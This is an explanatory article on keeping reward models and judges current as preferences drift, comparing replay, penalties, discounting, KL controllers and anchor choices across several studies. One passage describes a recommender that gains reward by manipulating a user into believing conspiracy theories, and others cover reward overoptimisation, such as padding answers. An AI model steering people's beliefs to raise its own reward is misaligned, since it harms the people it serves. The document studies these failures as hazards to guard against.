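A judge can also become useless by giving every answer the same score. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that alternates between writing answers and writing the rubric, or list of criteria, for grading them. A separate judge with frozen weights applies the rubric. When the model switched roles on a fixed schedule, the share of prompts on which all answers got the same score stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. The model can't learn to answer better from such prompts, because its training depends on differences between scores. Freezing the judge's weights doesn't help if the rubric stops distinguishing between answers.

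Their method, RACE, stores pairs of answers from prompts where the answers varied but the scores hardly did, then trains the rubric writer to separate the answers in each pair. The reward is the new score gap divided by the old one, limited to between −1 and 1. If the old rubric put one answer ahead by 0.1, a new rubric that puts it ahead by 0.3 earns the full reward of 1, while one that puts it behind by 0.05 earns −0.5. This anchors the order of the answers but lets the gap grow. RACE separated good answers from bad ones better than the fixed schedule on two public tests of judges.

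The anchor is only as good as the old ranking. When all the old scores are identical, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, and the rubric writer is rewarded for preserving that arbitrary choice.

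## Is it better to keep the old data than to penalise change?

A developer who has kept the old comparisons can train on them again alongside the new ones. This method, called replay, has often given the best results in experiments, because an anchor is only an approximate summary of the old data. But full replay takes more computation with every round, and sometimes the old data are no longer available. A penalty on change can then recover part of the benefit.

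### Four rounds with and without the old data

Wolf and colleagues ran the RLHF loop four times in a row. In each round, a policy with 410 million weights wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion weights picked the better answer in each pair. They then fitted a reward model with only 70 million weights and trained the policy on it for 6,000 steps. In the main comparison, the policy went back to its original weights at the start of every round. The reward model learned from one of three training sets:

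- Newest: the 1,000 comparisons from the latest round.
- Sample: 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from all rounds so far.
- All: every comparison so far, or 4,000 by the fourth round.

Most configurations had eight runs, and the newest-only one had four. Training on all the data gave the highest gold scores, and its lead was clearest when the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was between 50 and 200. The ranking was already the same in the second round. All three versions did much better than stopping after one round. With only one round, the gold score fell below zero at divergences beyond about 200. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

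The result is weaker evidence for keeping data from old rounds than it seems, because the winning reward model also had four times as much data. The sample did only slightly better than the newest batch, which was the same size, so most of the advantage probably came from the amount of data. Wolf and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger training sets reduced overoptimisation. A run with 4,000 new comparisons in the last round would have separated the two explanations.

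Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds also didn't correct a policy that had already overoptimised. A policy that continued from its previous weights overoptimised in the second round and never recovered. When the policy was restarted instead, with the same sampling method, results improved every round.

Wolf and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure forgetting under continued fine-tuning, because every reward model restarted from the same checkpoint and the newest-only model had never learned the earlier comparisons. They also didn't test a penalty for moving away from the previous reward model. The same gold model labelled every round, so no old label was ever out of date.

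### Combining old reward models

A developer can also keep the old reward models instead of the old data. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining them: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights to make a single model. When each reward model had 70 million weights, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million weights, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score improved results the most, and by the fourth round their results came close to those from training on all the data.

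Averaging or comparing scores means running every old model throughout policy training. Taking the lowest score has the further problem that the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the level of a model's scores, so a model that happens to score everything two points lower could supply the minimum every time. With averaging, the same shift would change every answer's score equally and leave the differences between answers unchanged.

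Averaging weights leaves only one model at the end, and it is the study's closest method to an anchored update. After round k, the average equals (k − 1)/k times the previous average plus 1/k times the newest weights. If the loss on each batch were a parabola with curvature 1, a squared-distance penalty with λ = k − 1 would give exactly the same average, so λ would be 3 by the fourth round.

Real networks don't have such simple losses, and the average of two good models can be a bad one. For example, the earlier unit computes b · max(0, a · x). The settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both return x for a positive input, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), returns 1.56x. Starting every model from the same checkpoint makes this less likely, since the models stay more alike.

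### A penalty on the reward model without old data

In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) tested a penalty on a reward model during continued fine-tuning. They split human comparisons of Reddit summaries into two batches, one about relationships and one about 28 other topics. They trained a reward model with 1.3 billion weights on the first batch, then on the second without access to the first. The penalty was an existing one, memory aware synapses (MAS). Like elastic weight consolidation, MAS estimates how important each weight is and restricts changes to the important ones, but it doesn't need labels.

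| Reward model | Accuracy on relationships | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| After the first batch | 74.4% | – |
| After the second, no penalty | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After the second, with MAS | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| Larger model trained on both batches | 76.2% | 75.9% |

The penalty halved the forgetting, from 4.7 points to 2.4, and barely reduced accuracy on the new topics. The test sets contain about 45,000 and 38,000 comparisons, so an unlucky choice of test questions can't explain the difference, but the table gives no error ranges for repeated training runs. Accuracy can also understate forgetting, because a prediction that falls from 0.88 to 0.55 still counts as correct. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of models trained with DPO on one set of preferences after another, points out that forgetting may shrink the margin between two answers without changing which one wins.

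The larger model in the last row has 6.7 billion weights, so it isn't a fair test of replay. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the smaller reward model on both batches, but they report only how well the resulting policy did, as scored by the larger model:

| How the reward model learned the second batch | Final policy score | Score lost on relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 2.50 ± 0.24 | 0.144 |
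| Fine-tuning with MAS | 2.61 ± 0.19 | 0.080 |
| Retraining on both batches | 2.67 ± 0.12 | 0.061 |

The order is consistent with a penalty recovering much of the benefit of replay, but the ranges overlap. In the last row, the policy also trained on prompts from both batches, which would reduce its forgetting regardless of the reward model.

### CPPO's constraint on the policy

CPPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, constrains the policy by penalising the squared change in each answer's log-probability. The penalty's weight is high for answers that were already likely and earn a high reward, which preserves them, and low for answers that were likely but earn a low reward, so that the policy can move away from them.

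The final policy scored 3.21 with CPPO and 2.67 with retraining on everything, but this doesn't show that a penalty beats replay. CPPO already scored 3.18 against 2.63 for ordinary PPO after the first batch, when there was nothing to forget, so nearly all of its lead came from better policy training. CPPO also did worse on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries (0.179 against 0.200).

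But its varying weights matter. When Zhang and colleagues gave every answer the same retention weight, which preserves the old policy's bad answers along with its good ones, the score on the second batch was 2.52, lower than the 2.69 of ordinary PPO.

### COPR: stored examples with a limit on change

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, from an overlapping team, combine a small store of old examples with a limit on how far the model may move on them. COPR also works on the policy, and it has no separate reward model. It learns each new set of preferences in three steps:

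1. Set a target. For each prompt, the program takes the current policy's relative probabilities for the answers and shifts them towards the ones people preferred, by a bounded amount.
2. Fit the target. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the policy's relative probabilities and the target.
3. Protect old targets. On stored examples from earlier tasks, the average squared difference may not exceed its value when the new task began. The coefficient λ rises while the policy breaks this limit and falls while the policy respects it.

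Suppose the policy gives two answers equal probability and the shift multiplies the odds of the preferred one by 4. The target probability for that answer is then 0.8. Once the policy reaches 0.8, training on the pair again doesn't push it higher. But under DPO's loss, repeated training on a stored pair keeps widening the gap between the two answers. Zhang and colleagues observed this in their experiments. DPO with replay also produced less varied text, with a share of distinct word pairs of 0.42, compared with 0.66 for COPR and 0.69 for human-written text.

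The main test had three tasks in sequence: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Separate preference models scored the answers from 0 to 1. All the methods used Llama with 7 billion weights, and those with replay stored 5% of the old examples. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of COPR one at a time:

| Version | Average score | Forgetting |
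|---|---|---|
| COPR | 0.778 | 0.019 |
| λ fixed at 1 | 0.759 | 0.028 |
| Plain replay of the stored examples | 0.752 | 0.025 |
| No use of stored examples | 0.712 | 0.056 |

Plain replay recovered more than half of what the model lost without stored examples, and the limit added a further gain. With λ fixed, the limit was hardly better than plain replay. So the extra gain seems to come mainly from adjusting the strength of the protection during training.

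Retraining on all the data still scored slightly higher, averaging 0.786 over the three tasks, compared with 0.758 for DPO with replay and 0.742 for CPPO. Zhang and colleagues also tested several methods on top of supervised fine-tuning, which scored 0.720 on its own. Elastic weight consolidation, which needs no old data, raised this to 0.736. DER++, which stores old examples together with the old model's outputs, raised it to 0.743. The difference between these two scores is about as large as their spreads.

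The store of old examples can be small. An earlier version of the paper, *COPR* (2024), varied the share kept. The average score was 0.764 with 1%, 0.778 with 2%, 0.774 with 5% and 0.784 with 10%. By the last task, 1% was only about 500 examples.

The ranking changed on a second benchmark, where the tasks were all of one kind and differed only in subject. CPPO scored 0.890, retraining on everything 0.879 and COPR 0.877, although the first two varied by more than 0.04 between runs. Zhang and colleagues think the ranking changed because the MAS penalty on CPPO's reward model works well for new subjects but limits its learning when the task itself changes. They didn't test this directly, but it is plausible, because a penalty based on the old weights becomes less accurate the further the model has to move.

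### Replay and restricted updates in robots

In robot experiments, Marta and colleagues update the reward model itself and compare co-training, a form of replay, with FLoRA, which limits the update to a small correction without using a penalty.

FLoRA's return on the original task was higher than co-training's in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and number of comparisons, while co-training did better on the new style preference in seven. Many of these gaps are smaller than the spread between runs, so the safest conclusion is that FLoRA did about as well as co-training without needing the old data. This differs from the language-model results, where retraining on everything usually did better than the methods without old data. The new styles were small additions to a task the robot already knew, which suits a small correction like FLoRA's.

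Marta and colleagues combined FLoRA with SURF, the method that also trains on unlabelled clips, but not with replay. The combination had a higher return than SURF alone on the original task in all twelve cases, and on the style in eleven. Extra training data and a restricted update therefore seem to help in different ways.

### What developers have reported doing

In 2022, Anthropic used a form of replay by mixing new comparisons with existing ones. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes a problem that arose in the policy without replay. The team fine-tuned the third version only on answers sampled from the second, and the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reported that this solved the problem.

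The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent example, which also concerns the policy. A team adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose training data are public. They mixed the new material with a subset of the original data and with text that the unmodified model had generated, including examples of its reasoning.

Even when the old data are gone, a form of replay is possible using generated text. For a reward model, the equivalent is to have the old model label new pairs of answers. If the labels are its predicted probabilities, this is the same as the anchor on predictions described earlier, so replay and penalties overlap.

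For policies, the choice of data may matter more than a penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning forgot less, mainly because it trains on the model's own outputs rather than because of the KL penalty. This could apply to judges that write out their reasoning and are trained with reinforcement learning, but an ordinary reward model doesn't generate its own training data.

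### When replay is costly or impossible

Developers can't always use the old comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' CPPO paper mentions privacy and the case of a developer who adapts an open model to a special field, such as games, without permission to use its original training data. Anyone who downloads a reward model without its comparisons would have the same problem.

If users have asked a company to delete their data, a penalty on change may not be an adequate substitute for replay. The old weights still reflect the deleted comparisons, and the penalty helps preserve their influence. A company that must also remove this influence would do better to retrain from a checkpoint that was never trained on the deleted data, using the comparisons it is still allowed to keep.

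Storage is rarely the problem with keeping old text comparisons. A million comparisons of about 6,000 characters each take up roughly 6 GB, less than the 16 GB needed for a copy of an 8-billion-weight reward model. Video clips of robots need far more space.

Repeated training is a larger cost. If all batches are the same size and every round retrains on everything so far, the total work grows with the square of the number of rounds. The table counts how many batches the reward model has to process in total, for one pass per round:

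| Rounds | Newest batch only | Newest plus 5% of the old data | All data every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 14 | 14 | 18.6 | 105 |
| 52 | 52 | 118 | 1,378 |

Retraining on all the data is practical for a few rounds. Over a year of weekly updates, though, it takes more than 26 times as much work as training on only the newest batch each week, while replaying 5% of the old data at each update only about doubles the work. One-pass updates keep the work from growing with each round by storing a summary of past comparisons instead of the comparisons themselves.

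### Why use both?

A small store of old comparisons can misrepresent the full set. For example, the few stored comparisons of a pair may all agree even though one rater in ten would dissent. Replaying those labels pushes the predicted probability of the majority's choice towards 1. The old model learned from many more comparisons and may have correctly predicted 0.9. Using its prediction as the target for the stored pair, instead of the labels, prevents this overfitting.

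Stored data can also leave out a whole kind of judgement. If we add politeness to the earlier two-feature example, the old weights are 2 for accuracy, 0 for agreeableness and 1 for politeness. In the new batch, every winning answer is less accurate by 0.5, more agreeable by 1 and less polite by 1. The developer has stored old pairs that set accuracy against agreeableness, but none that differ in politeness. The penalty in this example holds only the politeness weight in place, because past data determined it precisely. In each case, training continues until the model gives the new choices a probability of 0.90.

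| Protection | Old pair: more accurate, less agreeable answer wins | Old pair: politer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Replay only | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Penalty only | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Replay alone makes the politeness judgement worse than no protection does. It stops the model from fitting the new choices by trading accuracy for agreeableness, so the model changes the politeness weight instead. The penalty alone does the reverse. With both, the model fits the new batch and keeps both old judgements, but the weights grow to about (10.4, 8.4, 1), which makes it far too confident about pairs that differ only in accuracy. Holding all three weights in place would avoid this overconfidence but leave the new choices at their original probability of 0.12. A developer who combines the two methods should leave the replayed comparisons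 out of the penalty so that the update doesn't count them twice.

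## How strong should the anchor be, and when should it give way?

An anchor preserves whatever the earlier reward model learned, including its mistakes. Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 2, although people don't care about length, and the policy has learned to pad its answers. The next comparisons are between padded answers and, taken alone, would bring the weight down to 0. If the anchor has three times the precision of the new batch, the weight falls only to 1.50. Two more rounds bring it to 1.13 and then 0.84, and in each round the policy trains on a reward that still favours padding.

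The arithmetic is the same if people used to like long answers but no longer do. In both cases, the new comparisons are right and the anchor delays the correction.

A developer who knows which judgement is wrong can remove the anchor for that judgement alone. For example, if the error concerns length and the penalty is on predictions, the developer can drop pairs that differ mainly in length from the anchored set and keep the rest. But often nobody knows exactly what has changed, so the developer needs a general rule for how quickly to discount old evidence.

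### Discounting old comparisons

Preference drift is a real change over time in what people prefer. To deal with it, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO). They let the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model depend on time, so that answer A can beat answer B one year and lose to it the next. To estimate the current rewards, they give older comparisons less weight in the DPO loss:

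L = −Σ γ^a · log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here a is the comparison's age (0 for the newest batch), r is DPO's implicit reward, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary DPO. The method needs the old comparisons and their dates, so it is a form of replay in which old data gradually lose influence.

With a discount of 0.95 per batch, a comparison has 60% of its original weight after 10 batches, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50. The weights of all past batches add up to at most 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, so the model has an effective memory of at most 20 batches, however many have accumulated.

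Suppose preferences change suddenly after a long stable period. After n new batches, the new data make up 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the total weight. That share is 40% after 10 batches, passes one half at the 14th and reaches 90% at the 45th. If people used to choose A over B 80% of the time and now choose B 80% of the time, the model's prediction switches to B at the 14th batch. With weekly batches, that takes about three months. With a discount of 0.8, the prediction would switch after four batches, but the effective memory would be only five batches.

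An anchor of fixed strength also discounts old data in this way. If each batch's loss is a parabola with curvature h, an update with penalty (λ/2)(θ − θ_old)² gives the old estimate a weight of λ / (h + λ). Each update multiplies the influence of old data by this weight, so the weight is equivalent to γ. A discount of 0.95 corresponds to λ = 19h. The anchor in the length example has three times the batch's precision, which corresponds to a discount of 0.75 and a memory of four batches.

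### What Son and colleagues proved and measured

The proof doesn't assume any particular pattern of drift. It requires only a limit B, called the variation budget, on the total distance that the true weights move over T time steps. For a model with d features, Son and colleagues set

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

They prove that, with this discount, the policy's shortfall in current reward is at most proportional to d√B / n^(1/4) for n comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, versus four times as many under standard results for fixed preferences.

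We can check the formula against one of their simulations, in which eight true weights change from one pattern to another during the middle third of 100 time steps. The total movement is about 3.14, so the formula gives a discount of about 0.94. Accuracy stayed above 80% for discounts between 0.5 and 0.97, so the exact value hardly mattered. A sliding window, which discards everything older than a cut-off, eventually did as well if it was short enough to exclude the old preferences, but it took more training steps.

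They then trained Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, on three kinds of simulated drift. In one, survey answers from the United States gradually gave way to answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final country's preferences with more than 60% accuracy, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference.

In another test, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. The table shows the share of total weight that each method gives the later labels, assuming each of the 100 steps has the same number of comparisons.

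| Labels change at step | Share of weight on new labels, ordinary DPO | Share with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

When the labels changed late and for most pairs, ordinary DPO mainly learned the old preferences, and NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points. The two methods did equally well when the labels didn't change.

These experiments probably make discounting look safer than it is. Son and colleagues assigned comparisons to time steps at random, so recent batches covered the same topics as old ones. If recent batches in real use covered only computer code, discounting would weaken the older evidence that people dislike flattery without replacing it. The tests also scored only current preferences, so forgetting anything else did not lower a model's score.

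Choosing the discount is also easier in a simulation. The formula depends on B, how far preferences will move, which a developer doesn't know in advance. In a third test, where the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change. For a change at step 80, their rule would give about 0.77.

### Has anyone changed their mind?

New labels can differ from old ones even if nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose people prefer the shorter answer 70% of the time on each of 50 topics, and a new batch contains 100 comparisons per topic. By chance alone, the shorter answer will win 60% or less of the comparisons on about one topic. A developer who looks through the topics for signs of drift will probably find that one.

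The raters may also have changed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people pick the best of four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the hired raters only 38% of the time on the tone of a text and 46% on summaries. Replacing one group with the other would change many labels.

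Even a different mixture of the same groups can reverse the overall preference. Suppose one group chooses the shorter answer 80% of the time and another chooses it 30% of the time. If the groups are equally represented, the shorter answer wins 55% of comparisons. If the second group supplies 80% of the next batch, the shorter answer wins only 40%. Son and colleagues' survey data also leave unclear whether preferences changed or only the respondents did, because the "drift" comes from replacing Americans with people from another country.

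In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in phone apps that send health prompts. The people in one deployment may differ substantially from those in the previous one, and both technology and society change within a few years. They stress human oversight when developers revise such a system between deployments.

The system itself may have caused the change, which is harder to deal with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The first exposure reduces the system's reward by 100 points. Each later one adds 100, because Bob now likes what he sees. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises Bob's current approval at each moment gets the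 most reward by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

Sticking to Bob's initial preferences doesn't solve this. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when developers learned the reward, a system that maximised it would keep him one, and would win him back if he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because Bob would keep expressing the same preference. A strong anchor to the first reward model therefore risks lock-in, but weakening it lets the reward follow preferences that the system has shaped.

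Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. In Bob's case, this rules out everything except doing nothing. They also point out that the same rewards could arise from influence that seems desirable, such as piano lessons, instead of conspiracy theories, that a child dislikes at first and later loves. The rewards alone can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to decide which influence is acceptable.

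Extra data can still rule out some explanations for a shift in ratings. If the same raters judge some old pairs again and give the same answers as before, the shift more likely came from a change in who was rating than from raters changing their minds. A comparison group that hasn't used the system can show whether opinions were shifting anyway. This follows Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence, which compares how preferences develop with and without the system.

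### Fixed, rising and adjustable penalties

The simplest choice is a constant coefficient. *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests one in PESO, a language model system that predicts which product a person will choose next. PESO trains a small correction to the model on each new block of Amazon data and penalises its distance from the previous correction. PESO is a recommender rather than a reward model, but both have to follow changing tastes without losing lasting ones.

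Yoo and colleagues show why a constant coefficient can still treat different preferences differently. If the loss is approximately a parabola, then along each of its main directions

new estimate = [s / (s + λ)] · (best fit to the new data) + [λ / (s + λ)] · (old estimate)

where s measures how much the new data say about that direction. With λ = 2, the estimate moves 80% of the way to the new fit where s = 8 and 20% of the way where s = 0.5. Where s = 0 it doesn't move. If a customer who likes a certain brand buys nothing of that kind for a month, the model keeps the old preference.

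As they raised λ from zero, accuracy improved, then levelled off or fell. The best values were 2 for musical instruments and 5 for films and books. They also tested the final instruments model separately on customers returning after an absence and on new customers. The table gives a ranking score, which is higher when the item a person chose is nearer the top of the list.

| Method | Returning customers | New customers |
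|---|---|---|
| Continued training without a penalty | 0.0154 | 0.0116 |
| Freeze the previous correction and add a new one | 0.0164 | 0.0101 |
| PESO | 0.0170 | 0.0122 |

The penalty helped with both groups, although the differences are small and the table has no error ranges. The form of the penalty also mattered. PESO converts each block of weights into probabilities and penalises the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities. A plain squared distance often did no better than no penalty.

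A rising coefficient, like the one in AssistanceZero, makes sense when the target is fixed and the estimate keeps improving. Exact Bayesian updating has a similar effect, because precision accumulates with every batch. When preferences drift, the developer can multiply the old precision by a discount factor below one before each update so that precision doesn't keep growing.

Discounting precision everywhere also weakens the anchor on judgements that new data haven't tested. Suppose early comparisons gave a safety judgement a precision of 100, and no later batch has tested it. After 50 batches at a discount of 0.95, its precision is 7.7. A batch of careless comparisons with a precision of 10 would then move the estimate 56% of the way to the new value, compared with 9% without the discount. It is safer to discount precision only in the directions that the new data cover.

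### A controller that aims at a set amount of change

A developer can also choose how much the model should change and let a program adjust the coefficient. Ziegler and colleagues did this for the policy's KL penalty, because training runs with the same coefficient sometimes ended at very different distances from the original model. Their rule is

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

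β_new = β · (1 + 0.1e)

If the KL divergence is 0.05 and the target is 0.02, the relative error is 1.5. The rule limits this to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. Since no adjustment can exceed 2%, doubling β takes about 35 adjustments.

Similar controllers were still used for policies in 2026. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) multiplies or divides the coefficient by 1.5 when the KL divergence is more than 20% away from its target, so five adjustments can take the coefficient from its lowest allowed value to its highest. *Pixelis* (2026) also accounts for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. A related method, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), adjusts the coefficient separately for each pair of answers.

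Controllers that adapt the penalty's strength can fail. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward of a policy trained with an adaptive penalty began to fall partway through training. The policy had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty outweighed the reward.

Applying such a rule to a reward model extends the original idea. Ziegler and colleagues didn't anchor their reward model. At each retraining, they restarted it from the pretrained language model and fitted it to all the labels collected so far. For an anchored reward model, the developer could measure the KL divergence between old and new predictions on a fixed set of pairs. For example, moving every prediction from 0.8 to 0.7 gives a KL(old ‖ new) of 0.026.

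The developer would also have to adjust the coefficient more than once during each update or use larger steps. A policy goes through thousands of training steps, but a reward model may get one update a week. With one adjustment per update, Ziegler and colleagues' rule would take 35 weeks to double the coefficient.

A KL target also pushes the model to change when no change is needed. If a new batch confirms the old preferences, the KL divergence stays below the target and the controller keeps lowering the penalty coefficient. Eventually the model may start fitting noise in the labels. A controller for a reward model should therefore raise the coefficient when the model changes too much, but shouldn't lower it just because the model has changed very little.

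### Which earlier model to anchor to

The anchor can be the first reward model, the latest one or a moving average of all of them. The table again uses a weight of 2 and an anchor with three times the batch's precision. The moving average shifts 30% of the way to the new weight after each update. The first three columns of numbers show a permanent change in people's preferences, after which the right weight is 0. The last column shows one bad batch that indicates a weight of 0, followed by a batch that indicates 2 again, and the right weight is 2 throughout.

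| Anchor | Lasting change, after 1 batch | After 5 | After 10 | One bad batch, then a normal one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Latest model | 1.50 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.63 |
| Moving average | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 1.89 |

Anchoring to the first model protects best against a bad batch, but if each update fits only the newest data, the weight never falls below 1.50. Anchoring to the latest model allows full adaptation, but recovery from the bad batch takes longer. Anchoring to the moving average falls between the two.

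Anchoring only to the latest model also allows slow drift through many small steps. Suppose a trust region limits each update to a KL(old ‖ new) of 0.01, and biased labels keep pushing a prediction in the same direction. The first update can lower the prediction from 0.90 to only about 0.85. But after 13 updates, the prediction is close to 0.1, and the model has reversed its preference. The KL divergence from the first model is then about 1.7, but comparing each version only with the one before it would show no update over the limit.

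A developer can guard against this by anchoring to the latest model and separately measuring the distance from the first. If that distance passes a set level, people should review the model before the next update. Using the first model only for this check also avoids counting the earliest data twice, which can happen when training penalizes distance from both models.

Refreshing the reference model in DPO raises the same choice, and research on reinforcement learning suggests another option. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) trained agents in simulated worlds that changed gradually, such as one where a robot's mass rose and fell. Methods that protected earlier learning did better than methods that reset parts of the network. The best results came from a chain of copies that changed at different speeds, with each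 copy pulled towards its neighbours. These agents learned to predict the outcomes of their actions, so the result is only an analogy for reward models. Old knowledge also becomes useful again when the robot's mass returns to earlier values, but people's preferences may not return to what they were.

### A robot that learns to recognise success under new lighting

In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combine several of these safeguards in a reward model for robots. The reward model is a classifier that uses camera images to predict whether the robot has completed its task. A change of lighting can make a fixed classifier unreliable, so they update theirs while the robot works.

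When a person confirms a success, the image becomes a positive example. Images without a confirmation serve as provisional negatives. The classifier's own predictions never become positive labels, which prevents it from confirming its own mistakes. Three things then limit the change:

- The training loss includes 0.1 times the squared difference between the new classifier's raw outputs and those of the first classifier.
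- The program accepts an update only if its accuracy on held-out images, averaged over positives and negatives, exceeds 92%.
- The weights in use move only 10% of the way towards those of the accepted classifier.

The penalty on raw outputs suits this system because, unless a person confirms a success, the robot receives a reward only when the classifier's predicted probability of success exceeds 0.95 in two consecutive images. Shifting all the outputs by the same amount could change whether the robot receives a reward, but it wouldn't affect a comparison between two answers.

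Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier on two tasks while the scene changed twice. When the robot pushed candy, the updated classifier ended at about 96% agreement with the human confirmations, compared with 46% for the fixed one. When it stowed a medicine box, the figures were 91% and 40%. Random guessing would score 50%. Updating the classifier also seems to have helped the robot perform the tasks. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of trials with the candy and 73% with the box, compared with 70% and 47% in a separate test without classifier updates.

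The agreement scores came from images collected across all the scenes so far, so the updated classifier probably kept some of what it had learned earlier. But those images weren't held out from training, and a real success counted as a failure if nobody confirmed it. Each result comes from a single training run. Zhang and colleagues also didn't remove the penalty, the acceptance test or the gradual update one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered.

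They did test two other anchors on a simpler version of the system, in a task where the robot inserted a USB plug. One kept the network's internal features close to their earlier values, and the other did the same for the policy's average actions. With replay of old data but no anchors, the robot succeeded 77% of the time under the original lighting and 67% under the new lighting. Adding the anchors raised both figures to 100%. This supports combining replay with an anchor, although the evidence again comes from one run.

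The change in lighting was a favourable case for anchoring to the first model, because the images changed but a plugged-in cable still counted as success. If people had changed their minds about what counts as success, the same penalty would have held the model to an outdated goal.

### Checking an update before using it

No formula gives the right coefficient for every batch, so a developer has to try several and compare the results. Four checks cover the main ways an update can go wrong.

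It helps to keep some comparisons from every past batch out of training and check each batch separately, because an average over all of them can hide a large loss on one. It also helps to run the old and new models on the same pairs. Suppose that, of 200 pairs, the new model gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and 4 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by only 4 points, but if changes for better and worse were equally likely, 12 or more of the 16 would be for the worse only about 4% of the time.

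Accuracy on held-out comparisons from the new batch shows whether the model has learned anything. If it hasn't, the anchor may be too strong, or the batch may be mostly noise.

The next check is calibration, or whether the model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Among pairs where it gives one answer a probability of about 0.9, people should choose that answer about 90% of the time. This check can catch weights that have grown too large, even when accuracy looks normal.

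Finally, people should review pairs of answers on which the old and new models disagree. The reviewers shouldn't know which model preferred which answer. At least some should come from outside the group that labelled the new batch, since that group may repeat whatever was unusual about its labels.

The table below uses invented numbers for one update with three coefficients. In the last column, a higher share means more of the changes were improvements.

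| Coefficient | Old batches, average accuracy | Worst old batch | New batch | How often right when 90% confident | Disagreements where reviewers sided with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 74% | 71% | 61% | 82% | – |
| 0.1 | 69% | 58% | 73% | 79% | 41 of 90 |
| 1 | 73% | 70% | 71% | 89% | 27 of 40 |
| 10 | 74% | 71% | 63% | 84% | 6 of 8 |

A practitioner might interpret the results like this: "An anchor strength of 0.1 gives the best score on the new batch, but it beats 1 by only two points, and the score on one of the old batches has dropped to 58%. I want to know what's in that old batch. I wouldn't ship the 0.1 model, because it's overconfident and the reviewers backed fewer than half of its changes. With 10, the model has barely learned anything. The reviewers liked six of its eight changes, but eight is too few to judge by. I'd choose 1, look through the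 13 changes the reviewers rejected, and maybe try 0.5 as well."

That reading assumes the old labels are still correct. If people have changed their minds, a good update should score worse on old comparisons. Before rejecting the model trained with 0.1, the developer should ask current raters to judge a sample from the worst batch again. If they agree with the new model, the 58% reflects outdated labels. If they repeat the old choices, the model has lost preferences that people still hold.

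The case for weakening the anchor is strongest when returning raters change their judgments of the same pairs, the change lasts for several batches, and outside reviewers agree with it. The developer can then remove the affected pairs from the anchored set or lower the coefficient for a few updates. If only newly hired raters disagree with the old model, it is better to keep the anchor until the developer has decided whose preferences the model should represent. If the change appears only among people who use the system heavily, more comparisons from them won't show whether they have learned something or the system has manipulated them.
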